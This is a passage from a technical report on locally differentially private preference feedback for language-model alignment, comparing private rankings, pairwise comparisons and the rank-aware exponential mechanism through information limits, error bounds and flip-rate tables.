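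They checked this on three sets of real rankings. For each of the first two, about 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, ranked four alternatives. The third was the sushi survey, with all ten kinds. They also generated rankings from Mallows models. At budgets of 1 and 2, asking each person one question gave the lowest error, and the error rose with more questions. At budgets of 4 and 10, they report the lowest error when the number of questions per person was around half the budget. The pattern was clearer in the generated data, which matched the theory's assumptions.

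Randomised response generally did better than adding Laplace noise to each answer and rounding, and its lead grew with the number of alternatives. With 2,500 people, a budget of 2 and moderately consistent generated rankings, the gap in Kendall tau distance was 2.4% for 15 alternatives, 11% for 30 and 32.5% for 45. At that budget each person answers one question, and the reported answer is the true one 88.1% of the time with randomised response, compared with 81.6% with rounded Laplace noise.

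For groups of about 5,000 people, Yan and colleagues recommend a privacy budget of 1 for lists of up to 15 alternatives and 3 for longer ones. They consider the relatively large budget needed for acceptable accuracy a limitation of the local model. Even without privacy noise, the method had trouble when there were fewer people than pairs of alternatives, because some pairs had too few answers to settle their order.

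That last condition matters for language models. If 5,000 people each compare one pair from the same eight answers, each of the 28 pairs gets about 179 reports. At a privacy budget of 1, those carry about as much information as 38 noise-free comparisons. With only one or two people per prompt, most pairs get no reports, so the trainer can't recover a ranking for each prompt and has to pool single comparisons from many prompts.

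## When a longer list stops adding information

Chen and colleagues argue that hiding a full ranking takes so much noise that the ranking loses its advantage over simpler feedback. Parts of the argument are sound. A clean ranking of eight answers contains more information than a clean comparison, and under rank-level privacy the usual ways of releasing a whole ranking preserve less of the order than one noisy comparison does. But high sensitivity alone doesn't prove the conclusion, because an untried mechanism might do better. The experiments don't prove it either, because they include models trained on clean rankings and on noisy top-B labels, but none trained on a privately released full ranking.

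A limit that holds for every possible mechanism would settle the claim, and the definition of LDP is enough to derive one. The figures that follow are calculated from that definition, not from trained models. They support the claim for rank-level privacy at budgets of about 1 or less, but contradict it for item-level privacy, the guarantee Chen and colleagues use.

### A limit for every mechanism

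A ranking of eight answers carries up to 10.6 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a comparison of two answers carries up to 0.69 nats.

Suppose the trainer receives an output $o$. For each possible ranking $\phi$, let $r(\phi)$ be the trainer's belief in $\phi$ after seeing $o$, divided by the belief before. By Bayes' rule,

$$r(\phi)=\frac{Q(o\mid\phi)}{Q(o)},$$

where $Q(o)$ is the overall probability of the output. Under rank-level privacy all rankings are neighbours, so the largest of these ratios is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the smallest. Their average, weighted by the prior beliefs $P(\phi)$, must also be exactly 1, because the trainer's beliefs add up to 1 both before and after.

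The information in the output is $\sum_\phi P(\phi)\, r(\phi)\ln r(\phi)$. The curve $r\ln r$ bends upwards, so pushing the ratios towards their extremes raises this sum. The worst case for privacy is therefore one in which every ratio is either some value $a$ or $a e^{\varepsilon}$. Because the average is 1, the choice of $a$ determines what share of the rankings has the higher ratio, and the information becomes

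$$\ln a + D(1-a), \qquad D=\frac{\varepsilon e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

This is largest at $a = 1/D$, where it equals

$$D-1-\ln D.$$

No output can reveal more about the ranking than this limit allows. The limit does not depend on the length of the list, the trainer's prior knowledge, or any detail of the mechanism. It applies even to a device that uses the ranking to decide what to report, for instance by comparing the answers the rater ranked best and worst.

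The table compares the limit with two simple releases that use randomised response. The first reports which of two answers a rater prefers, when either is equally likely. The second reports a rater's favourite of eight answers, when all eight are equally likely. All figures are in nats.

| Rank-level budget | Most that any release can reveal | One comparison | Favourite of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
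| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 1.008 | 0.502 | 1.005 |
| 4 | 1.670 | 0.603 | 1.504 |

At a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, one comparison provides 90% of the maximum information that any release of a ranking could provide, whether the list has eight answers or eight hundred. The gap almost closes at smaller budgets, because both quantities approach $\varepsilon^2/8$. At a budget of 3, the maximum is twice what a comparison provides, so longer lists could add information again. The maximum keeps rising with the budget, while a comparison can never provide more than 0.69 nats.

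A comparison reveals less if its result is predictable. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, a private report on that pair reveals 0.072 nats at a privacy budget of 1, well short of the 0.123 maximum for that budget. A collector can avoid much of this loss by choosing pairs that an existing reward model scores about equally.

### Why one comparison comes so close

Half of the 40,320 possible rankings place A above B, and a report that A beats B makes each of these $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely relative to the rest. In the worst case of the derivation, the output does the same for a share $(D-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ of the rankings, which is 34% at a budget of 1. That is not far from half, so the comparison loses little relative to the worst case.

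Exactly a third of all possible rankings place answer A above both B and C. Suppose the device chooses three of the eight answers at random and uses randomised response to report the rater's favourite among them. At a budget of 1, the report is true 57.6% of the time and reveals 0.1233 nats, which matches the limit to four decimal places. A rater who reads three answers can therefore supply practically as much information under this privacy budget as one who ranks all eight.

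The ideal share falls as the budget grows, to about a fifth of the rankings at a budget of 2 and a ninth at 3. Naming the favourite of eight answers works so well at 3 because it picks out an eighth of the rankings, which is close to the ideal share. The gain doesn't come from the full order. A Mallows ranking of eight answers with a rank-level budget of 3 reveals only about 0.09 nats, less than a fifth of what a single comparison reveals.

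### Item-level privacy changes the answer

The limit depends on every pair of rankings being neighbours, so it doesn't apply to item-level privacy. The next table shows how much information, in nats, each of three releases reveals about a ranking of eight answers at a privacy budget of 1, if all rankings are equally likely beforehand.

| Release | Item-level | Rank-level |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 0.111 | 0.111 |
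| Mallows ranking | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Four separate comparisons | 0.444 | 0.031 |

Under item-level privacy, the Mallows ranking provides almost 1.5 times as much information as one comparison, and four comparisons between separate pairs provide four times as much as one. Longer lists also keep adding information, because every two extra answers make another separate pair. The device can report each new pair at the full privacy budget, which adds 0.111 nats.

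Under rank-level privacy, asking for a longer ranking and releasing it whole can give the trainer less information than a shorter ranking would. A Mallows release conveys 0.111 nats with two answers, 0.030 with four and 0.010 with eight, because the noise grows faster than the amount of information a ranking can hold.

The item-level gains come from weaker protection of the ranking as a whole. Both list releases in the item-level column have a rank-level loss of 4. At that loss, a rater could instead send a single comparison that is true 98.2% of the time, which reveals 0.603 nats, more than either list release. But that comparison would almost openly reveal the order of the two answers, which the item-level guarantee is meant to prevent. The list is therefore better only for raters who want to hide the positions of individual answers and don't mind revealing a good deal about the ranking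 as a whole.

### From information about a ranking to learned rewards

A trainer wants to learn rewards that describe many raters, not to recover one rater's ranking. Part of any ranking is the rater's own random variation, which doesn't help to estimate those rewards, so a release can be informative about the ranking without being equally useful to the trainer.

The simplest case is again the one in which all answers have nearly equal rewards under the Plackett-Luce model. The value of a clean choice among $K$ answers is then proportional to $(K-1)/K$. Randomised response over the $K$ possible favourites multiplies this by

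$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}\right)^2.$$

When $K=2$, this factor equals the one in Wu and colleagues' formula for randomised comparisons. The table shows how many private comparisons each report is worth to the trainer when every report uses the whole budget.

| Report | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 1 |
| Favourite of three | 0.83 | 1.22 |
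| Favourite of four | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Favourite of eight | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Upper limit for any release of a ranking of eight | 1.9 | 8.4 |

At a privacy budget of 1, the favourite of three gives 11% more information about the ranking than a pairwise comparison does, but is 17% less useful for learning rewards. At a budget of 3, the favourite of eight gives twice as much information about the ranking as a comparison, but is only 6% more useful for learning rewards.

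The last row comes from an argument similar to the one for the information limit. A release helps to estimate the rewards only to the extent that the ratios $r(\phi)$ vary together with the slope of the ranking's log-probability as the rewards change. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this joint variation by the product of the two variances. Under rank-level privacy, the variance of the ratios is at most $\sinh^2(\varepsilon/2)$. A private ranking of $m$ answers is therefore worth at most

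$$2\cosh^2\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\frac{m-H_m}{m-1}$$

private comparisons, where $H_m = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For eight answers at a budget of 1 this is 1.9, and for a list of any length it stays below 2.55. Without privacy, a ranking of eight is worth 10.6 comparisons.

This bound allows lists a larger advantage than the information limit does, and possibly a larger one than any mechanism can achieve. One simple release, which reports whether a randomly chosen answer is among the rater's top five, is worth 1.02 private comparisons at a budget of 1. So for learning rewards under rank-level privacy, the calculation rules out a large advantage for lists at that budget, but not a modest one.

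### A general theorem on private data

A limit of the same kind, but for private data in general, comes from Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two hypotheses about the distribution of the true data, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the resulting distributions of what the devices release. For every mechanism that satisfies $\varepsilon$-LDP, they prove that

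$$D_{\mathrm{kl}}(M_1\|M_2)+D_{\mathrm{kl}}(M_2\|M_1)\le \min\{4,e^{2\varepsilon}\}\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,\|P_1-P_2\|_{\mathrm{TV}}^2.$$

The left side measures how much evidence one release provides for distinguishing the two hypotheses. The term $\|P_1-P_2\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$ on the right is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to the same event. For small budgets, the right side is close to $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared distance. Duchi and colleagues conclude that, for budgets below 1, local privacy reduces the effective sample size from $n$ people to at most about $\varepsilon^2 n$, ignoring constant factors.

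A longer list does not help by increasing the total variation distance when the trainer is asking only which of two responses, A or B, is better. Suppose one hypothesis gives A a reward higher than B's by $h$, and the other swaps those two rewards and keeps the other six responses' rewards the same. Under Plackett-Luce, the event whose probability differs most between the hypotheses is "A ranks above B". Its probability is $\sigma(h)$ under one hypothesis and $\sigma(-h)$ under the other, whatever else is on the list. The total variation distance is therefore the same for a full ranking as for a direct comparison of A and B, so the theorem gives both the same bound.

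Without privacy noise, when the rewards are nearly equal, a full ranking of eight answers contains about 1.5 times as much evidence about A and B as a direct comparison, because it shows how far apart they are in the list as well as which one ranks higher. Most of this extra evidence is lost when the privacy budget is small.

Duchi and colleagues also find that in many problems with $d$ unknown quantities, the effective number of people falls further, to about $\varepsilon^2 n/d$. One such problem is estimating the average of a private vector. The positions of eight answers form such a vector, so this further loss applies when a device tries to report all of them at once.

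### Private comparisons and private favourites

For comparisons, the extra loss does not arise. Chowdhury and colleagues study a reward that is a linear function of $d$ fixed and public features, with weights $\theta^*$ that the trainer has to learn. They prove that any estimate $\hat\theta$ based on $n$ locally private comparisons has an expected squared error of at least the order of

$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n}.$$

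This measure of error gives more weight to combinations of features that vary more in the data. The term $d/n$ is the error that remains without privacy, and the other term is the error that privacy adds. The added error is the same as the error from having $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2 n$ clean comparisons, with no further division by $d$ because the secret is a single bit however many features the reward has.

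Their own estimator nearly reaches this bound. With high probability, its error before squaring is at most a constant times

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out a term for the chance of failure. The constant grows exponentially with the largest difference in reward that the trainer allows for, so the upper and lower bounds agree only when that difference is moderate. At a budget of 1, the factor in front of the square root is 2.16, and at 0.1 it is 20. Squaring 2.16 gives 4.7, the number of private comparisons needed to replace one clean one.

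In an appendix, Chowdhury and colleagues extend the method to lists. The rater sees $K$ answers and picks her favourite by the Plackett-Luce model, and her device reports that favourite by randomised response over the $K$ possibilities. The factor in the error bound becomes

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At a privacy budget of 1, this term of the bound rises from 2.16 for two answers to 3.33 for four and 5.66 for eight. The other terms don't shrink to reflect the benefit of choosing from more answers, so the bound overstates the disadvantage of long lists. Even with that benefit included, the favourite of eight is worth only about a quarter of a comparison in the calculation for nearly equal rewards.

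This appendix qualifies Chen and colleagues' statement that listwise alignment under LDP "remains unexplored". They cite the paper by Chowdhury and colleagues as work on pairs, but it had already given a locally private way to learn rewards from choices among several answers, with a proof of accuracy. The method also satisfies rank-level privacy, because only the rater's favourite affects the report. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their version of Plackett-Luce departs from the standard one, in which the rater gives the whole ranking. They trained no language model and tested their methods only on synthetic comparisons with up to ten features. Earlier work had therefore explored private feedback on lists in theory, but it had not studied private full rankings for alignment or used private lists of any kind to train a language model.

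### Whether more raters solve the problem

Averaging over many raters reduces the noise in rankings, but it also reduces the noise in comparisons. If $n$ raters each release a ranking independently with a rank-level budget of 1, the trainer receives at most $0.123n$ nats in total. The same number of balanced comparisons supplies $0.111n$ nats. Adding raters therefore doesn't change the relative value of the two kinds of feedback.

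Research on combining private rankings into a group ranking supports this answer. The usual goal is the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest average Kendall tau distance from the rankings of the $n$ people. Finding it exactly is computationally hard, so researchers prove guarantees of the form

$$\text{expected distance}\le\alpha\cdot\text{smallest possible distance}+\beta.$$

The approximation ratio $\alpha$ allows for a shortcut in the computation, and the additive error $\beta$ includes the effect of the privacy noise. These guarantees provide rank-level protection. The table gives the results for the local model, without constant factors. The designer can make the ratios $1+\xi$ and $5+\xi$ as close to 1 and 5 as they like.

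| Method | Approximation ratio α | Additive error β |
|---|---|---|
| Alabi and colleagues, estimating all pairs | 1 + ξ | m³/(ε√n) |
| Alabi and colleagues, sorting with fewer questions | 5 + ξ | m^2.5 log m/(ε√n) |
| Hillebrand and colleagues | 2 | m^2.5/(ε√n), times logarithmic factors |

To estimate all pairs, Alabi and colleagues use a mechanism by Duchi and colleagues that is about $m$ times more accurate than splitting the privacy budget across all comparisons. But its error of $m^3/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ is no better, apart from constants, than the error from asking each person to compare one random pair. With about $m^2/2$ pairs, each pair would receive about $2n/m^2$ reports, and the error in its estimated majority would be of order $m/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$. Summed over all pairs, that error is also of order $m^3/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$.

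Their sorting method lowers the error by using KwikSort, which needs only about $m\log m$ of the comparisons. The collector divides the people at random into $m$ groups and puts each question to one group. Each person answers a number of questions proportional to $\log m$, so nobody's device has to release a full ranking. However, later questions depend on earlier answers, so the devices have to wait through several rounds of questions.

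The method in the last row removes the waiting and improves the ratio. Introduced in *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2025), it minimises the footrule distance, which adds up how many places each answer moves between two rankings. This distance is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance, so the best ranking by footrule is at most twice as far from the group as the best by Kendall tau. Finding the best footrule ranking means assigning answers to places so as to minimise the sum of each answer's average distance from its assigned place in people's rankings.

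Releasing each of those costs separately would leave little of the privacy budget for each one, because one person's position for an answer affects the cost of every place. Hillebrand and colleagues instead have the devices report on nested blocks of places. With eight answers, the blocks are places 1 to 8, then 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, then four blocks of two, and then the single places. Each position belongs to only four blocks, and the collector can rebuild all the costs from the block totals.

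In all three methods, halving $\beta$ takes four times as many people. Longer lists also need more people. The largest possible Kendall tau distance grows as $m^2$, so for the methods whose error grows as $m^{2.5}$, the error as a share of all pairs scales as $\sqrt m/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$. Doubling the list's length then takes about twice as many people to keep the same share of mistakes. Alabi and colleagues find that their sorting method starts to beat an arbitrary ranking once $n$ exceeds about $m/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

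These guarantees assume that everyone ranks the same list, which rarely happens with language models. When the trainer pools reports from many prompts, the bounds of Chowdhury and colleagues apply instead. More raters still reduce the error, but privacy multiplies the number needed to reach a given error.

### Whether the trainer can correct for the noise

The trainer knows the flip rate exactly and can use it to correct the bias that the flips cause, but this doesn't recover the lost information.

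*Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* explains that flipped comparisons no longer follow the model that produced the originals. In the earlier example, 80% of raters preferred A to B, but at a budget of 1, only 63.9% of the reports favoured A. Under Bradley-Terry, the true difference in reward is 1.39, but a trainer who fits the model to the unadjusted reports will estimate 0.57. Larger differences shrink more, so a true difference of 2.94, or 95% agreement, becomes 0.89. At this budget, the estimated difference cannot exceed 1, however strong the true preference or however many people respond, because at most 73.1% of the reports can favour one answer.

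One remedy is to include the flip rate in the model and choose the weights that make the noisy reports most probable. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse this estimator but can guarantee its accuracy only when the budget exceeds the largest difference in reward that the trainer allows for. If that difference is 2, which corresponds to 88% agreement, the budget must exceed 2. At smaller budgets the loss function may not be convex, and the proof fails.

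They therefore design a different loss. Let $s = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ be the probability of a true report and $z$ the model's current difference in reward between A and B. When the report favours A, the loss is

$$-s\log\sigma(z)+(1-s)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr).$$

When the report favours B, $\sigma(z)$ and $1-\sigma(z)$ swap places. The added term with the factor $1-s$ accounts for the chance that the report is false. If the rater truly prefers A, the terms in $\log(1-\sigma(z))$ cancel when averaged over the random flip, leaving $2s-1$ times the ordinary loss for preferring A. On average, the corrected loss therefore has its minimum in the same place as the clean one, and it stays convex at every budget above zero.

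Suppose that at one training step the model is undecided between A and B, and the rater prefers A. With a clean label, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is −0.5, which moves the model towards A. At a budget of 1, the corrected slope, scaled so that its average is right, is −1.08 when the report is true and +1.08 when it is false. The average is still −0.5, because true reports outnumber false ones by 73.1% to 26.9%. But each step is more than twice as large as the clean one, and more than a quarter of the steps go in the wrong direction. The average squared slope is 4.7 times as large as with clean labels, the same factor as in the error bound. The only way to reduce the resulting variation is to collect more reports.

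Correcting the bias is more complicated when people choose their own privacy budgets. The method in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* removes the bias and also gives less weight to noisier reports. Wu and colleagues' formula includes a factor by which randomised response reduces the value of a comparison, and the method's accuracy depends on the average of this factor over all users. By this measure, one comparison from a person with a budget of 4 counts for as much as about 370 from people with a budget of 0.1. No other method can improve on this method's rate by more than a logarithmic factor using the same private comparisons.

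## Releasing only a noisy top group

Under item-level privacy, the trainer can learn more from a ranking than from a single comparison, if what the device sends is well chosen. Chen and colleagues propose the rank-aware exponential mechanism (RAEM), which uses the whole ranking on the rater's device but sends only a noisy version of her top group. The trainer receives a yes or no for each answer, which is the format KTO requires.

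### How the mechanism works

The device takes one ranking $\phi$ of $m$ answers and a chosen group size $B$, and goes through five steps:

1. Find each answer's position $\phi(i)$, from 1 for the best to $m$ for the worst.
2. Give each answer the weight $B + \tfrac12 - \phi(i)$, which is positive inside the true top group and negative outside it.
3. Score every possible group of $B$ answers by adding up its members' weights.
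4. Draw one group at random, favouring those with high scores.
5. Send that group as an unordered set, and nothing else.

Write $U(\phi,G)$ for the score of a group $G$. The device draws $G$ with probability

$$Q(G\mid\phi)=\frac{e^{\eta\,U(\phi,G)}}{Z},\qquad \eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\max(B,\,m-B)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With eight answers, a group size of 4 and a budget of 1, the weights run from 3.5 down to −3.5 and $\eta$ is 1/4. The true top four scores 8, and the device draws it from the 70 possible groups 7.3% of the time, about five times as often as a random draw would. Replacing the fourth answer with the fifth lowers the score by 1 and makes the group 22% less likely. The bottom four scores −8 and comes up about once in 750 draws. The drawn group contains at least three of the rater's true top four just over half the time, compared with 24% for a random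 group.

Every group has the same number of members, so the constant $B+\tfrac12$ adds the same amount to every score, and the draw depends only on the sum of the members' positions. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of a given set filling the first $B$ places of a Mallows ranking also depends only on the sum of the set's true positions, and falls exponentially as that sum grows. RAEM is therefore equivalent to drawing a Mallows ranking with dispersion $\eta$ and sending its first $B$ answers without their order.

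A device that sends a whole Mallows ranking of eight answers needs a dispersion of 1/7 for an item-level budget of 1. Because RAEM discards the order, it can use 1/4, which keeps the draw closer to the rater's true ranking. If the device drew the ranking with a dispersion of 1/7 and then discarded the order, the rater's favourite would be missing from the top group 36.1% of the time, compared with 26.9% under RAEM.

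The link also gives a fast way to sample. A device can easily list 70 groups, but 30 answers have about 155 million possible groups of 15. The device can instead run the insertion algorithm for Mallows rankings with the larger dispersion and keep the first $B$ answers. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-$k$ rankings* (2020) gives an algorithm that draws only the first $k$ places, in time roughly proportional to $k$.

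Drawing a whole group at once has a precedent in the central model. *A Joint Exponential Mechanism For Differentially Private Top-$k$* (2022) selects the $k$ most popular items from many people's data in a single draw, instead of picking them one at a time and dividing the privacy budget among the picks. In its experiments, this method was the most accurate of those satisfying pure differential privacy, the guarantee used for rankings throughout this report.

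### Why it satisfies item-level privacy

The proof compares the probability of one fixed group under two rankings that differ by a single move. That probability is $e^{\eta U}/Z$, so the proof must show that $Z$ stays the same and $U$ changes by a limited amount.

For any ranking, each set of $B$ positions corresponds to exactly one group. Changing the ranking changes which group gets which score, but the list of 70 scores stays the same. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\eta U}$ over that list, so it stays the same too.

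Now suppose one answer moves down $L$ places, so that the $L$ answers it passes each move up one place. There are two cases:

- If the group excludes the answer that moved, its score rises by 1 for each member that moved up. A group has $B$ members, so the rise is at most $B$.
- If the group includes the answer that moved, its score falls by $L$ and regains 1 for each other member that moved up. The net fall equals the number of passed answers outside the group, which is at most $m-B$.

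A move up the list is the same change in reverse. The sensitivity of the score is therefore $\max(B, m-B)$, or 4 in the running example, and one move changes the probability of any group by a factor of at most $e^{4/4}=e$. When the first answer drops to last place, the group of answers originally ranked 2 to 5 gains 4 points, so the bound of 4 is exact.

RAEM leaves out the usual factor of 2 in the exponential mechanism because $Z$ is constant. Liu (2016), in *Generalized Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, shows that the standard version uses only half its nominal budget in such cases. Keeping the 2 would raise the chance of leaving out the rater's favourite from 26.9% to 37.8%. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) divides by the range of the score changes instead of twice the sensitivity. That wouldn't help RAEM,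 since one move can raise one group's score by 4 while lowering another's by 4, a range of 8.

### Randomised response on the same labels

A simpler device can work out the true top-$B$ labels and flip each one independently. One move changes at most two labels, so each can have a budget of $\varepsilon/2$. The device then keeps each label with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{1+e^{\varepsilon/2}},$$

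which is 62.2% at a budget of 1, and flips it the remaining 37.8% of the time.

Researchers had used this calibration for other data. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2017) analyses a survey in which each person holds one of $d$ values, encoded as a row of $d$ bits with a 1 for the true value and 0s elsewhere. Changing the value changes two bits, so the privacy proof is the same. *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) also describes an unequal version, which keeps the 1 half the time and flips each 0 with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. That version suits a row with many 0s and a single 1. With four labels of each kind, it would flip 38.4% of the labels on average, slightly more than the equal version.

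Flipping each label independently also changes the size of the top group. At a budget of 1, randomised response marks exactly four of eight answers as good only 28% of the time, while RAEM always sends four. The trainer can still use the randomised-response labels for KTO, which doesn't require equal numbers of good and bad answers, but one list may contribute six good answers and the next only two.

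### Where the errors fall

The next table gives flip rates, in percent, for eight answers and a group size of 4 at the three budgets that Chen and colleagues use in training. The rates are symmetric about the boundary.

| True position | Budget of 0.5 | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 8 | 37.8 | 26.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 or 7 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 9.8 |
| 3 or 6 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 or 5 | 48.2 | 46.4 | 37.4 |
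| RAEM, average | 42.9 | 36.3 | 17.9 |
| Randomised response, every position | 43.8 | 37.8 | 18.2 |

The two methods have similar average flip rates and differ mainly in where the errors fall. At a budget of 1, RAEM makes fewer errors than randomised response on the two best and two worst answers, and more on the four in the middle. For longer lists split in half, RAEM's average flip rate at this budget rises towards 38.0%, slightly above that of randomised response, so its only advantage is where its errors fall.

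RAEM's labels also preserve some of the rater's order. With randomised response, her first and fourth choices have the same 62.2% chance of a good label, so the trainer can't learn which she preferred, however many lists are collected. With RAEM, the chances are 73.1% and 53.6%, so over many lists the kinds of answers raters put first will get more good labels than the kinds they put fourth.

The favourite stays in the top group of a Mallows ranking with probability $(1-e^{-\eta B})/(1-e^{-\eta m})$. When $B$ is half of $m$, this equals $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the chance of a true report in randomised response on a single comparison. This probability does not depend on the length of the list, which explains why Chen and colleagues found that the flip rates for the first and last answers stayed stable as lists grew.

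No mechanism with item-level privacy can do better at both ends. Let $f_1$ be the flip rate for an answer in first place, and $f_m$ the flip rate for the same answer after it moves to last place. The guarantee has to cover this single move, so

$$1-f_1\le e^{\varepsilon}f_m \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-f_m\le e^{\varepsilon}f_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $f_1+f_m\ge 2/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. So at a budget of 1, the two flip rates average at least 26.9%, which is exactly what RAEM achieves.

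Chen and colleagues argue that errors near the boundary of the top group do less harm because the labels there are already ambiguous. A wrong label on the rater's favourite pushes the model away from an answer she clearly liked, whereas her fourth and fifth choices may be almost equally good. Results from Wu, Qian and colleagues support this. When they trained on corrupted rankings, swaps between near-ties did far less harm than putting the wrong answer first.

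Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study this pattern of noise in general. They prove that if labels flip most often where the true label is most uncertain, the noisy labels still rank cases correctly on average. The proof requires a further condition, which always holds when good and bad labels flip at equal rates. In one test, they flipped 39% of the training labels for handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart. A basic linear model trained on these labels still classified 83% of new digits correctly, and a method suited to this kind of noise classified 88%.

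The theory also shows a disadvantage of RAEM. Its bound on a classifier's excess error is proportional to $1/(1-2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the highest flip rate for any case. For RAEM, that rate is 46.4%, which gives a factor of 13.8, compared with 4.1 for randomised response. Randomised response therefore gives a better guarantee to a trainer who wants to know exactly which answers belong in the top four. However, the bound treats mistakes about the first and fourth answers as equally serious, which developers rarely do.

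### What the optimality theorem covers

RAEM's weights fall by 1 with each position, but a designer could choose any weights that fall from first place to last. Chen and colleagues compare such choices by the difference between the first and last weights, $w_1-w_m$, divided by the sensitivity $\Delta_w$ of the resulting score. They prove that

$$\frac{w_1-w_m}{\Delta_w}\le\frac{m-1}{\max(B,\,m-B)},$$

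and that evenly spaced weights reach this maximum.

The proof uses the gaps between neighbouring weights. When an answer moves the length of the list, each answer it passes moves across one gap. The worst-case group includes the $K$ largest gaps, where $K=\max(B,m-B)$, so the sensitivity is their sum. For a given sensitivity, the best choice is to make the remaining gaps as large as these $K$, because they add to the total difference without increasing the sensitivity.

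With eight answers and a group size of 4, the maximum is 7/4. At a budget of 1, replacing the last-ranked answer in a group with the first-ranked one therefore makes the group $e^{1.75}$, or about 5.8, times as likely.

The criterion does not account for the positions between first and last. If the designer gives a weight of 1 to each of the true top four and 0 to the rest, the ratio in the theorem falls from 1.75 to 1, and replacing the last answer with the first makes a group only 2.7 times as likely. But replacing the fifth answer with the fourth also makes a group 2.7 times as likely, compared with only 1.3 times under RAEM. Equal weights within each half give a flip rate of 36.0% at every position, so their average flip rate is slightly better than RAEM's. Chen and colleagues include this version in their training experiments to test whether the order within each half helps.

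The theorem also states that only evenly spaced weights reach the maximum, which is wrong when the group has one member or leaves out only one answer. In those cases $K$ is $m-1$, so the sensitivity includes every gap and all falling weights reach it. The choice of weights still affects accuracy. With a budget of 1, RAEM marks the right favourite among eight answers 19.5% of the time. Giving the favourite a weight of 1 and the rest 0 raises this to 28%, with the same privacy guarantee.

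### The cost under rank-level privacy

If the whole ranking can change, a group can go from holding the best $B$ places to holding the worst. Its score then falls by $B(m-B)$, because each of its $B$ members drops by $m-B$ places on average. Multiplying by $\eta$ gives RAEM's exact rank-level loss,

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{B(m-B)}{\max(B,\,m-B)}=\varepsilon\min(B,\,m-B).$$

Randomised response has the same loss because at most $2\min(B,m-B)$ labels can change, each with a budget of $\varepsilon/2$. At an item-level budget of 1, both mechanisms have a rank-level loss of 4 in the running example, below the general bound of 7. Over ten lists, the user-level loss is 40 instead of 70. Comparing the two mechanisms at equal item-level budgets is therefore also fair under the stricter definitions.

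Randomised response and RAEM have the same worst case, but RAEM can reveal more in a typical case. Suppose an observer knows that the rater holds one of two exactly opposite rankings and guesses whichever fits the released labels better. At an item-level budget of 1, the observer is right 75% of the time with randomised response and 81% with RAEM. The features that make RAEM's labels more useful to the trainer also make them more useful to this observer. Under rank-level privacy with a budget of 1, no observer could be right more than 73.1% of the time.

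The table compares four releases that all have a rank-level loss of 4 at an item-level budget of 1. Information is in nats and assumes a rater who is equally likely to hold any ranking. The last column uses the earlier calculation for nearly equal rewards, in which the unit is one comparison protected with a budget of 1.

| Release | Information, item-level budget of 1 | Information, rank-level budget of 1 | Private comparisons it is worth, item-level budget of 1 |
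|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response on eight labels | 0.241 | 0.016 | 2.1 |
| Top group, equal weights within each half | 0.278 | 0.018 | 2.4 |
| RAEM | 0.345 | 0.023 | 4.2 |
| Four separate comparisons | 0.444 | 0.031 | 4.0 |

For learning rewards, RAEM's labels are about twice as useful as those from randomised response, although the average flip rates are nearly the same. Equal weights provide little of that gain, so most of it comes from the order within each half. But the four separate comparisons are almost as useful for learning rewards and reveal more about the ranking. They also require less of the rater, who makes four choices instead of ranking eight answers. Chen and colleagues don't test this alternative.

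Under rank-level privacy with a budget of 1, the device has to run RAEM with an item-level budget of 1/4. The favourite's label is then wrong 43.8% of the time, and the fourth answer's label 49.1%. The group carries 0.023 nats of information, about a fifth as much as one private comparison. For learning rewards, it is about 0.3 times as useful as one such comparison.

A released group can carry more information than this. Subset selection, which *Optimal Compression of Locally Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2021) attributes to Ye and Barg, also releases a group of fixed size, but the group hides a single value. Applied to a ranking, it would send a few answers that include the rater's favourite more often than chance would, with the rest chosen at random. *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016) proves that the best group size for estimating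 the frequencies of $d$ values is $d/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ rounded up or down, which gives two or three for eight answers at a budget of 1.

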